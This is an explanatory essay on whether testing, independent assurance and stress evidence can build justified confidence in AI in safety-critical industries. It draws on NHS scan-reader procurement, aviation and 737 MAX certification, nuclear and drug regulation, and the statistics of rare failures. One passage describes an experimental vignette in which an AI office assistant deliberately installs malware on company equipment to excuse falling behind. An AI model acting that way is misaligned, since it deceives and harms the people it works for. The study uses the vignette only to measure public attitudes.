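# Confidence in AI in safety-critical industries: what testing, independent oversight and stress evidence can establish

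## What does it mean for an industry to have confidence in AI?

In safety-critical industries, such as medicine, aviation, nuclear power and road transport, faulty equipment or software can injure or kill people. Companies now sell artificial intelligence (AI) into these industries, and many people in government and business argue that buyers and the public will rely on it only if somebody tests the systems openly, an independent body checks the tests, and the evidence covers harsh conditions as well as ordinary ones. This argument involves both whether an AI system deserves confidence and whether people actually have confidence in it, which they may do for good reasons, bad reasons or hardly any reason at all.

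### A hospital buys a scan reader

In July 2023 NHS England, which leads England's public health service, launched a £21 million fund for AI tools that help read chest X-rays and CT scans, partly to find lung cancer sooner. The money went to 12 regional imaging networks covering 66 hospital trusts, just over half of England's acute trusts. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed ten of the networks as they bought the tools. It illustrates how many people a supplier has to satisfy before a hospital starts using such a tool.

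Before bidding, suppliers had to show that they met data protection and cyber security rules and the requirements of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices in the UK. Each network then convened a panel of radiologists, radiographers, chest doctors and IT staff to score between four and nine bids. Some panels also included finance and procurement staff. Some panel members admitted that they lacked confidence in their ability to tell the bids apart, and others had more technical paperwork than they could take in. Once a network had chosen, its trusts ran their own data and patient safety approvals, and many would not or could not process another organisation's forms. Senior clinicians asked who would be responsible for a missed diagnosis, but the training did not cover this.

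Patients had the least say. Four networks planned posters, leaflets or media posts, one was considering direct contact, one would tell patients who asked, and two had no plans to tell them anything. The study does not cover insurers, but techUK, a technology trade body, reports in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* (2026) that insurers now consider a company's AI checks when they decide on coverage. This is a general statement, not a finding about hospitals.

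These groups also want different things, so a single accuracy figure will not address all their concerns. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* (2026) gives each a distinctive priority: personal safety for patients, clinical workflow for clinicians, productivity for administrators, and system safety for regulators.

NHS England expected the first AI tools to go live in December 2023. They were running in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025. Most of the causes of delay that Ramsay and colleagues list are practical problems rather than distrust: slow contracting, complaints and legal challenges from losing bidders, incompatible IT and overworked staff. Better safety evidence would probably have done little to shorten the delay. The hospitals were also not depending on the AI very heavily, since staff had to finish their own reading of a scan before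 looking at the AI's.

### Trust, trustworthiness and calibrated confidence

Trust is the willingness to depend on a system or organisation that one cannot fully check. Psychologists similarly define it as an intention to accept vulnerability because one expects good things of the other party. *From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026) used that definition in interviews with 18 radiologists at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich.

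An AI system is trustworthy if it has the properties that justify depending on it, whether or not anyone trusts it. For example, a trustworthy AI that reads scans finds tumours in images from the hospital's own scanners and patients, and still finds them after the next software update.

People can trust a system that is untrustworthy or distrust one that is trustworthy. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a UK government advisory body, called the first error "misplaced trust". Its report *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) called the second "unjustified mistrust", which leaves good technology unused.

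A radiologist who trusts software too much might glance at a scan it has marked clear at the end of a long shift, sign it off, and miss a tumour that the software also missed. Researchers call this automation bias. Seven of the 18 radiologists interviewed raised it, mostly as a worry about the future, so the interviews don't establish how often it happens. A hospital that trusts software too little might reject a tool that can catch blood clots in the lungs because a few false alarms have put staff off. Earlier experiments reviewed in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found that people often prefer human advice to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs better.

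But people sometimes leave a tool unused for reasons other than mistrust. Two of the radiologists said they would ignore even a very accurate system if it slowed them down. A doctor may also trust a tool but wait for the hospital to validate it before using it. Adoption figures are therefore a poor measure of whether people trust a tool, and an even poorer measure of whether it deserves their trust.

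Confidence in AI is calibrated when it rises and falls with how safe the system actually is. Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) recorded something close to this in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*. Before their hospital's AI arrived, radiologists were guardedly willing to use it. The registrars (doctors in specialist training) then lost trust in it after seeing its false alarms and low sensitivity, meaning it missed things it should have found. One called it "too junior at the moment". Their trust moved in the right direction, but interviews cannot show whether it fell by the right amount. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (2026), a survey of Romanian healthcare professionals, describes the aim as "calibrated rather than maximal adoption".

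### Testing, assurance, audit and certification

Testing means running a system on set tasks and comparing its performance with a requirement fixed beforehand. For example, an AI system that reads scans might have to flag a minimum share of the known cancers in old scans. Assurance is the wider job of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, and it includes testing.

In an audit, an auditor checks an organisation's claims or practices against a standard and states a conclusion. An auditor might check whether a supplier investigates reports of missed tumours as its own procedures require. In certification, an authorised body formally states that a product or process meets a standard.

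CDEI took its model of assurance from accountancy. The model involves three parties: the organisation responsible for what is being examined, the practitioner who examines it, and the user who relies on the result. They need an agreed subject, suitable criteria, enough evidence of adequate quality, and a conclusion. In the hospital case, the user is the trust and, indirectly, the patient, neither of whom was present when the supplier ran its tests.

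People in this field use "certification" for individuals as well as products. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) uses it to mean recognition that a professional is competent. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) favours certifying professionals as the first step and leaves the certification of AI products out of its scope. Under such a scheme, a hospital would know that the person who examined the scan reader was qualified, but it would not have a certificate for the scan reader itself.

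### Why one supplier's accident costs the others

Sector-wide confidence is confidence in a technology among an industry's operators, buyers, insurers, regulators and public. It depends on more than the quality of each product, because outsiders usually cannot tell one supplier from another. The NHS panels had specialists and months of time, and some of their members still struggled. An insurer or a patient has much less to judge by. The economist Jean Tirole worked out in 1996 that when outsiders can observe individual behaviour only imperfectly, they judge each member by the group's record, so newcomers suffer for what their predecessors did.

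In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied how accidents at US chemical plants affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. They looked at 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed somebody, and compared the other companies' share prices over the next five days with the prices expected had there been no accident. In December 1984, a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. An average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% before Bhopal and about 1.1% after it. One insurance broker said at the time that Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no", even to chemical operations that posed no danger to the public. US nuclear operators had already learned from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that one company's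 accident could harm the others.

One system's failure may damage confidence in AI more widely than it would for most technologies. Manoli and colleagues asked people to read about an office assistant, either human or AI, who deliberately put malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind. In the second of their two experiments, with 684 participants, those who read about the AI thought worse of AIs in general, while those who read about the human did not think worse of humans in general. Moral judgements of an imaginary assistant are quite different from a hospital's purchasing decisions. Manoli and colleagues also summarise 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues that are a little closer, because they concerned wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. There too, people generalised from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one human's failure to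 other humans.

When firms share a reputation, each is also tempted to let the others pay to protect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies sell scan readers and that an accident at any of them costs every one of the ten £1 million in lost business. Spending £200,000 on extra testing would cut one company's yearly chance of an accident by five percentage points. That would save the ten companies £500,000 a year on average, so the group would gain from the testing. But the company paying for it would save only £50,000 of that, so it doesn't do the testing.

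The chemical industry responded to Bhopal with Responsible Care, a programme of safety codes and public outreach run by its trade association. Once it was in place, an accident at one firm barely reduced other firms' share prices, and firms that had not joined were protected as much as members. Yet earlier studies found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members, and critics pointed out that no outside body certified that members followed the codes. Barnett and King suspect that the protection came from openness, including plant tours, advertising and the quick flow of information after an accident. Pollution is different from accident risk, and share prices reflect investors' expectations rather than public feeling, so the case does not prove that confidence returned without much improvement in safety, but it is at least a plausible example.

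A scheme can separate careful firms from careless ones only if it meets stricter conditions, which Barnett and King take from the economics of signalling. Joining must be worthwhile for careful firms but not for careless ones. Somebody credible, usually an outside auditor, must verify compliance, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish firms individually. People who call for tested and independently checked AI are in effect asking for such a scheme.

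### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, their case has five steps, and each of them could be false.

1. Tests can show that a system is safe enough. The scan reader finds enough of the cancers, in patients like this hospital's, to justify using it.
2. Evidence under stress shows that this holds when conditions are bad. "Stress" here means conditions deliberately harsher than normal use, such as blurred images, an unfamiliar scanner or a rare disease.
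3. Independent checkers make the evidence credible. The supplier does not control their income, their appointment or their conclusions.
4. The evidence reaches those who must rely on it, in a form that they can use. The NHS panel members who drowned in technical documents show how this step can fail even when a supplier discloses a great deal.
5. Those people adjust their confidence to the evidence, downwards as well as upwards.

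If all five hold, confidence across the industry will follow safety, and careful suppliers will no longer pay for careless ones.

Premises 1 to 3 concern deserved confidence, and premises 4 and 5 concern actual confidence. CDEI made nearly the same distinction between an "information problem", finding out whether a system is trustworthy, and a "communication problem", getting that finding to people in a form they can use to decide what to trust. Premise 3 also bears on actual confidence. A good checker catches errors, which affects how much confidence the system deserves, but a well-known name on the certificate may persuade people whether or not the checker caught any errors. The UK government observes that who provides the assurance matters to the public as much as how they do it.

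If only the first three premises hold, safe tools go unused. It is more dangerous for only the last two to hold, because people then act on reassurance that the tests do not justify.

### Who makes the argument today

The UK government argues that assurance can raise confidence in AI, which supports adoption and, in turn, economic growth. It valued the British assurance market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and thinks it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adoption come down. It also says that the quality of what assurance firms sell is "currently unclear" and that no officially accredited body issues any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. In January 2026, the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement under the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute. In June, it set up a consortium to build an assurance profession.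 BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* (2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, explaining that for people to benefit from AI, "they need to be able to trust it".

The Norwegian company DNV (2026), which has worked in shipping and energy for decades, calls for a structured case that ties each claim, such as "the system is safe", to evidence and stated assumptions. It adds that a one-time check is not enough because models, data and operating conditions change, so someone has to keep re-establishing premises 1 and 2 for as long as the system is in use. DNV sells assurance and so has an interest in this conclusion, but that is no reason to doubt that software updates can make an earlier check out of date.

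Groves and colleagues, at the British Ada Lovelace Institute and the American Center for Democracy and Technology, note that aviation and pharmaceuticals have long used assurance. They expect a more professional assurance industry to help companies demonstrate trustworthiness. Their 15 interviews with practitioners and experts made them cautious about how to make the industry more professional, and they warn that certifying assurance professionals is no "silver bullet".

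The fullest version comes from the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for formal tests modelled on the driving test, special sites and simulations for difficult cases, and a publicly funded independent body that would publish results much as crash-test ratings are published now. Companies would have to report accidents and near misses to that body, and manufacturers would have to show that a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use. These proposals address the first four premises. On the fifth, the committee mostly hopes that published results would help to raise public trust. But it also says that it does not want the public to trust such systems broadly, only to know their risks and benefits. People who knew those might reasonably trust some of the systems less.

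## What made people trust aviation, nuclear power and medicines?

Testing and independent oversight helped build trust in aviation, nuclear power and medicines, and people who want the same for AI often cite this history. But trust in these industries also depended on long experience with products that hardly changed, and on penalties that companies feared. Both are harder to arrange for AI than a test is.

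### Aviation's three safeguards

Commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. The sociologist John Downer calculates in his review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls* that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal accidents a year.

The first safeguard was type certification, in which a government approves an aircraft's design before anyone can sell it. The United States introduced it in 1927 under a law that the young industry had requested in the hope of winning customers, and no single disaster prompted it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) describes the current system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews engineering data, inspections and tests for the design, then approves the factory and finally each finished aircraft. Once the aircraft are flying,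 airlines and repair stations must report serious failures, and the FAA can order every operator to inspect or replace a part.

The second safeguard was independent accident investigation. In 1935 an airliner crash in Missouri killed a US senator, Bronson Cutting. The government department that investigated the crash also ran the radio beacons that guided aircraft, so it was partly judging its own work. Congress created a separate Air Safety Board in 1938. Today's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) dates from 1967 and has been fully independent of the Transportation Department since 1975. It identifies the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but the FAA decides what airlines must do.

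Confidential reporting came last. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The FAA's first attempt at one did badly because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take their licences. In 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names from them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for honest mistakes that pilots report promptly.

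Flying became far safer over these decades, but jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts arrived in the same period, so the timing alone cannot show how much the safeguards contributed. Woodlock, a sociologist of law at Lund University, notes that some scholars see no direct link between regulation and aviation's safety record, although the more common view is that legislation is responsible for much of it.

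### Why tests cannot explain the safety record

The FAA requires each safety-critical system on an airliner to run for more than a billion flight hours, on average, before it fails. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that no test could establish this. A single system would have to run for over 114,000 years without failing, and running many copies side by side doesn't shorten the time enough.

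Engineers therefore test parts to a lower standard and calculate how reliable they are in combination. Suppose a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, and the aircraft carries two but needs only one to fly. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million.

But parts often fail for a shared reason. Birds fly in flocks, so an aircraft that has taken a bird into one engine is more likely than usual to take one into the other. If, hypothetically, one failure in a hundred also disabled the second part, the chance of losing both would be about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher than calculated. To measure these connections precisely enough, engineers would again need impossibly long tests.

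A test may also differ from real service in ways that nobody has noticed. To check that an engine can survive bird strikes, the FAA has testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The birds are freshly killed, because thawed birds have lost moisture, and they travel at 200 knots. Critics want 250, because aircraft are allowed to fly that fast at low altitude, while the FAA replies that 200 puts more stress on the fan blades. A disagreement of this size would hardly matter for most machines, but it might for one that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours.

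Yet airliners are about as reliable as the calculations say. We know this because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft almost continuously, for years. Downer attributes the accuracy of the regulator's forecasts to experience with earlier aircraft rather than to the tests. A new airliner is so similar to earlier ones that their service record is a good guide to how it will perform, and manufacturers have spent decades investigating failures and correcting small details. For example, after two de Havilland Comets were lost in the 1950s, investigators found that cracks had started at the corners of the windows, a problem that pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Such lessons are often very specific, so they stay useful only if the next aircraft resembles the last. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight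 controls and composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners, even though both promised large savings in weight and fuel.

Concorde departed from the pattern. It flew at more than twice the speed of an ordinary airliner and needed a new wing shape, new alloys and unusual landing gear. Regulators approved it. It had one fatal crash in 27 years but made only about 50,000 flights, which by Downer's reckoning makes it at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners.

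One crash is weak evidence for a failure rate. The idea of slow change also has a weakness. Downer acknowledges a study by Slayton and Spinardi in which many aviation engineers described the move to composite materials as radical, but he answers that this only shows how conservative the engineers are. If a change that engineers call radical still counts as slow, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. The arithmetic about testing, which is the stronger half of the argument, doesn't depend on this.

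In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls rigorous analysis and oversight vital, but says they stop being enough long before a system is as reliable as airliners need to be. Tests may get a system to one failure in 10,000 hours, but each further tenfold improvement depends on rarer events, which engineers are less likely to have thought of. His book *Rational Accidents* (2024) develops this argument and concludes that aviation's methods transfer to other technologies much less well than people suppose.

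### Trusting the engineers instead of the aircraft

The FAA delegates much of its checking to engineers employed by the manufacturers, as Downer describes in *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), an early version of his article *Trust and technology* (2010). These engineers usually have 15 to 20 years' experience and often work on the very aircraft they assess. In 1980 there were about three of them for each member of the FAA's certification staff, and by 1992 there were eleven. A government audit in 1993 found that they were doing 90 to 95 percent of all regulatory activities.

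The FAA delegates certification work partly to save money and partly because outsiders don't know enough. A 1989 internal review found that FAA staff had delegated nearly all the certification of the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because they did not understand it well enough to contribute to the tests. Downer concludes that the FAA has replaced a technical question with a social one, judging whether the engineers are competent and honest and letting them judge the aircraft.

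This may seem a conflict of interest, but defenders reply that crashes ruin manufacturers, so the company wants what the regulator wants. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, passengers came to distrust the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. TWA took out full-page advertisements saying it owned none, airlines around the world cancelled their options to buy it, and the manufacturer eventually had to merge with Boeing. Passengers could tell one aircraft from another, so the penalty fell mostly on the company responsible rather than on all airliner makers. But Downer also points out that a manufacturer can stake its survival on a new model, which gives it a strong reason to finish on time, and this could describe the 737 MAX as well.

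### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators first certified the 737 in 1967. To compete with the new Airbus A320neo, Boeing fitted the old design with larger engines in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing corrected for this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS relied on only one.

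The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, shows how many people had a chance to stop this:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told it.
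- In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and more pilot training. An employee acting for the FAA agreed to the plan.
- In 2015 another query came from an employee with the same role, who asked whether the failure of one sensor could set MCAS off. Boeing kept the single sensor.
- In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later the FAA let Boeing delete MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed to this did not know about the redesign.

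The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out that the crew should cut electric power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warning messages in the maintenance log but not the remedy. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after take-off and killed 157 more, making 346 in all.

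China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March. American airlines could not fly it again for 20 months.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee saw this as evidence that the rules were defective. The working relationships in the system had failed too. The FAA had chosen to trust the judgement of Boeing employees who acted on its behalf but reported to Boeing managers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of those who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

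The 737 MAX case also shows a danger in relying on service records. The 737's long history was good evidence about the parts of the MAX that had not changed. But the more a regulator relies on such a history, the more a company gains by presenting something new as a minor modification. Downer observes that no regulator can define a "light modification" perfectly, so much depends on whether the company is willing to be candid.

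In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act made it illegal to put undue pressure on the employees who act for the FAA, and it repealed parts of a 2018 law that had pushed the agency to delegate more and certify faster. According to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*, the FAA must now approve those employees directly and appoint safety advisers to stay in touch with them. Manufacturers must adopt formal systems for managing safety risks, and a summary from Senator Cantwell's office, *Division V*, adds that these must include confidential reporting for employees. The act did not end delegation, as Flying's *Briefing March 2021* (2021) reported. It is hard to see how Congress could have done so quickly, since the FAA office that mainly oversees Boeing's airliners had about 40 staff in 2021.

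In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it. Nobody died. Downer found this failure more worrying in one respect than a subtle one, because securing bolts is among the easiest parts of building a reliable aircraft.

Airlines carried a record number of people in 2019 despite the MAX crashes. But other governments became less willing to rely on the FAA's judgment, and the Congressional Research Service notes that differences between American and European regulators became public after the grounding. The crashes seem to have damaged confidence in Boeing and the FAA much more than confidence in air travel.

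### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Much the same thing had occurred at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, without serious damage, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission urged the industry to set standards and share its experience, and that December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

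INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant and scores it from 1 (best) to 4 (significant operating problems). It does not publish the results, and it usually leaves out the plant's name when it shares lessons with other plants. The industry provides all its funding, so it is far from independent in the usual sense.

The political scientist Joseph Rees explained why it worked anyway in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After Three Mile Island, every company understood that an accident at the worst plant could close the best one. INPO's president presented the scores to the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting, where a poor result was humiliating and gave the other executives good reason to be angry. Bad scores could also raise a company's insurance costs. The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backed up this pressure with its power to shut a plant. In 1987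 it closed Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. After the closure, INPO's president sent the owners a scathing assessment of their management, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the government had shown that it would close a plant.

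Unplanned shutdowns at American plants became much rarer in the following years. But the public could not see INPO's scores, and there is little sign that the scores reassured people. The regulator approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012, partly because reactors had become expensive. INPO mainly gave confidence to people who could see its results or feel their effects, such as executives and insurers.

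The nuclear industry cannot demonstrate its reliability in the way that aviation can. Only about 400 commercial reactors existed in 2011, and Downer calculates that even if they had run perfectly since the start of the nuclear age, they would not have accumulated enough hours to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Reactors also differ from one another far more than airliners do. One estimate he cites is that there has been one serious meltdown for every 3,000 years of reactor operation, which for 400 reactors would mean one every seven or eight years. The industry replies that accidents in old or foreign designs are weak evidence about other plants. Downer answers that the accident-free years of those designs must then be weak evidence too.

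### Medicines and the 1962 law

American drug companies have had to show that new drugs are safe since 1938, the year after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The 1938 law did not require them to show that the drugs worked. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries gave to pregnant women, later caused severe malformations in around 10,000 babies. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

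In October 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that their products worked through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". This was an odd response to the thalidomide scandal, because the drug's fault was that it was dangerous, and the existing safety law had already helped to keep it off the US market. The scandal won enough votes to pass a reform that some senators had been pursuing for other reasons. Under the new requirement, the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products that it had approved on safety alone and found about a thousand of them ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half.

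In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's authority comes from its reputation among groups including doctors, scientists, drug companies, Congress and patients, as well as from the law. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide made the agency famous as a protector of the public. That reputation helped it demand expensive trials from companies, and the trials gave doctors more reason to trust its approval. Carpenter also shows that FDA reviewers had started to consider efficacy in the 1950s, so the 1962 law requiring proof of efficacy partly confirmed existing practice.

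On this account, people trust a medicine largely because they trust the regulator that could have refused to approve it. That trust can be misplaced, since the regulator's reputation rests on a few famous decisions. The painkiller Vioxx passed its trials and was approved in 1999, but its maker withdrew it five years later because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Medicines still have one great advantage for testing, which is that pharmacies sell the same molecule that was used in the trial, so the evidence isn't made out of date by changes to the product.

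### Responsible Care, a scheme without penalties

The natural comparison with INPO is Responsible Care, the programme that seems to have protected chemical companies' share prices after Bhopal.

Its effect on conduct was much less impressive. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, among others, found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members. They used the toxic emissions figures that American factories must report to the government. Companies that polluted more than was usual for their industry were more likely to be members, and some results suggested that members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. A company could sign the codes, enjoy the improved reputation and change very little, because the trade association neither sent inspectors nor expelled anyone for poor performance.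 The association began to require outside certification only in the mid-2000s.

INPO's members also wrote their own standards and paid for their own inspections. But INPO's inspectors went into the plants, each member's rivals heard its results, and a regulator with the power to close a plant was watching. The comparison is imperfect because pollution is easier to measure than the risk of a meltdown, and nuclear companies had more to fear from one another's accidents. Still, it suggests that standards do little if companies lose nothing by ignoring them.

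### Which of these causes does AI have?

Tests contributed to confidence in aviation and medicines mainly by removing bad products early. This worked because the products changed slowly or not at all, and because regulators could keep products that failed off the market. In aviation, a long service record then provided the evidence about rare failures that tests could not. Penalties gave companies a reason to act on what the tests and the record revealed. Four industries are too few to say how much each cause contributed, but where penalties were missing, as in Responsible Care, the other causes had little measurable effect.

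AI has plenty of tests, but the penalties for failing them are uneven. A regulator can stop hospitals from using an AI scan reader because the law treats it as a medical device, whereas the general-purpose models that companies now build into many products usually face no such barrier. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

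AI's service record is harder to interpret than an airliner's. A popular model can accumulate more hours of use in a week than a type of airliner does in years, so hours are often plentiful. But a plane crash is obvious, while a hospital may not discover for years, if ever, that its software missed a tumour. Airliners also do one job in fairly similar conditions, whereas a general-purpose model might summarise medical notes for a hospital and help plan power grid repairs for a utility. Success at the first task is weak evidence that it will succeed at the second.

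AI most obviously lacks the slow pace of change. Developers replace their leading models within months and adjust them in between. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions on which each finding depends, that findings lapse when those conditions no longer hold, and that automatic monitoring check for changes between full reviews. A hospital would then know when its evidence had expired, but it would still lack the years of experience that an airline has with its aircraft. Downer's reply to the nuclear industry also applies to AI. A developer who dismisses an old model's failures because the new one is different cannot also claim credit for the old model's good record.

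The older industries still have something to teach. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, most of them about weapons and international agreements. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, is harder to detect and changes faster. Hatz replies that a difference can be informative, because it is useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

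In this case the difference is partly a matter of choice. A hospital can insist on a fixed version of its scan reader, keep it for several years, record its errors and accept a new version only after it has worked well somewhere less dangerous, much as airlines let the military try out electronic flight controls first. Waiting meant that airlines burned more fuel, and a hospital that waits might miss tumours that the newer version would have found.

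## How much can tests show about rare failures?

A hospital that uses the same version of its scan reader for years can at least count the errors. Before it buys the tool, it has only test results, and a test with no failures proves less than most people expect. Simple arithmetic shows why, and it is the same for scans, car journeys and flight hours.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of the cases it meets, and that each case is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through one case is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough cases that a system as bad as p would pass them all no more than one time in twenty:

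(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is about −p, so n must be at least about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For a failure rate of one in a thousand, the exact answer is 2,995 cases and the rule gives 3,000. To show that its scan reader misses fewer than one cancer in a thousand, a hospital would have to test it on 3,000 cancers without a miss. If one scan in a hundred shows a cancer, that would take 300,000 scans.

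To demonstrate a rate of one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate on American roads, a car would have to drive 300 million miles without killing anybody. For aviation's one failure in a billion flight hours, the test would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft. Downer's figure is a third of that because it covers only one billion hours.

These numbers are minimums because they assume that the test produces no failures. One failure raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p, and two raise it to about 6.3/p. The 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would pass this test at most one time in twenty, not that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

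### Software and the billion-hour requirement

In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long it would take to see a failure when testing software that people's lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they took a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take, on average, more than 1.1 million years with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

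Butler and Finelli also asked whether finding and fixing bugs would reach the required failure rate sooner. Engineers can plot how the failure rate falls as they remove each bug, then extend the line to predict later rates. For one program that earlier researchers had tested, the line reached the required rate after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years.

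Butler and Finelli found that testing can take far less time when a system rarely receives new inputs in service and testers can feed them in quickly. A program that gets one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to process it would take 16 days to test to the same standard. A flight control computer gets ten or more inputs a second, so this doesn't help aviation. It might help a hospital, since software that reads scans could work through an archive much faster than new scans arrive. But somebody has to establish the right answer for every scan, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking answers often takes longer than running the program.

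Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how likely a program is to keep running without failure when nothing else is known about it except how long it has already done so. On their assumptions, a program that has run for T hours without failing has a T / (T + t) chance of running for another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one in eleven chance of lasting another 10,000. It would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of lasting a billion more.

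Extra testing improves reliability less and less, because testers find the frequent faults early and are left with the rare ones. In tests of one military-style command and control system, nearly twelve times as much running time led to less than four times as long between failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

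### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND Corporation, applied similar arithmetic to cars. It took the US rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and calculated how many miles a driverless fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety relative to those rates with 95% confidence.

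| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the rule of three. In the second row, failures occur and the tester wants to measure their rate. Chance makes a count of x events vary by about √x, so measuring a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96 events. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths. The third row also requires the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

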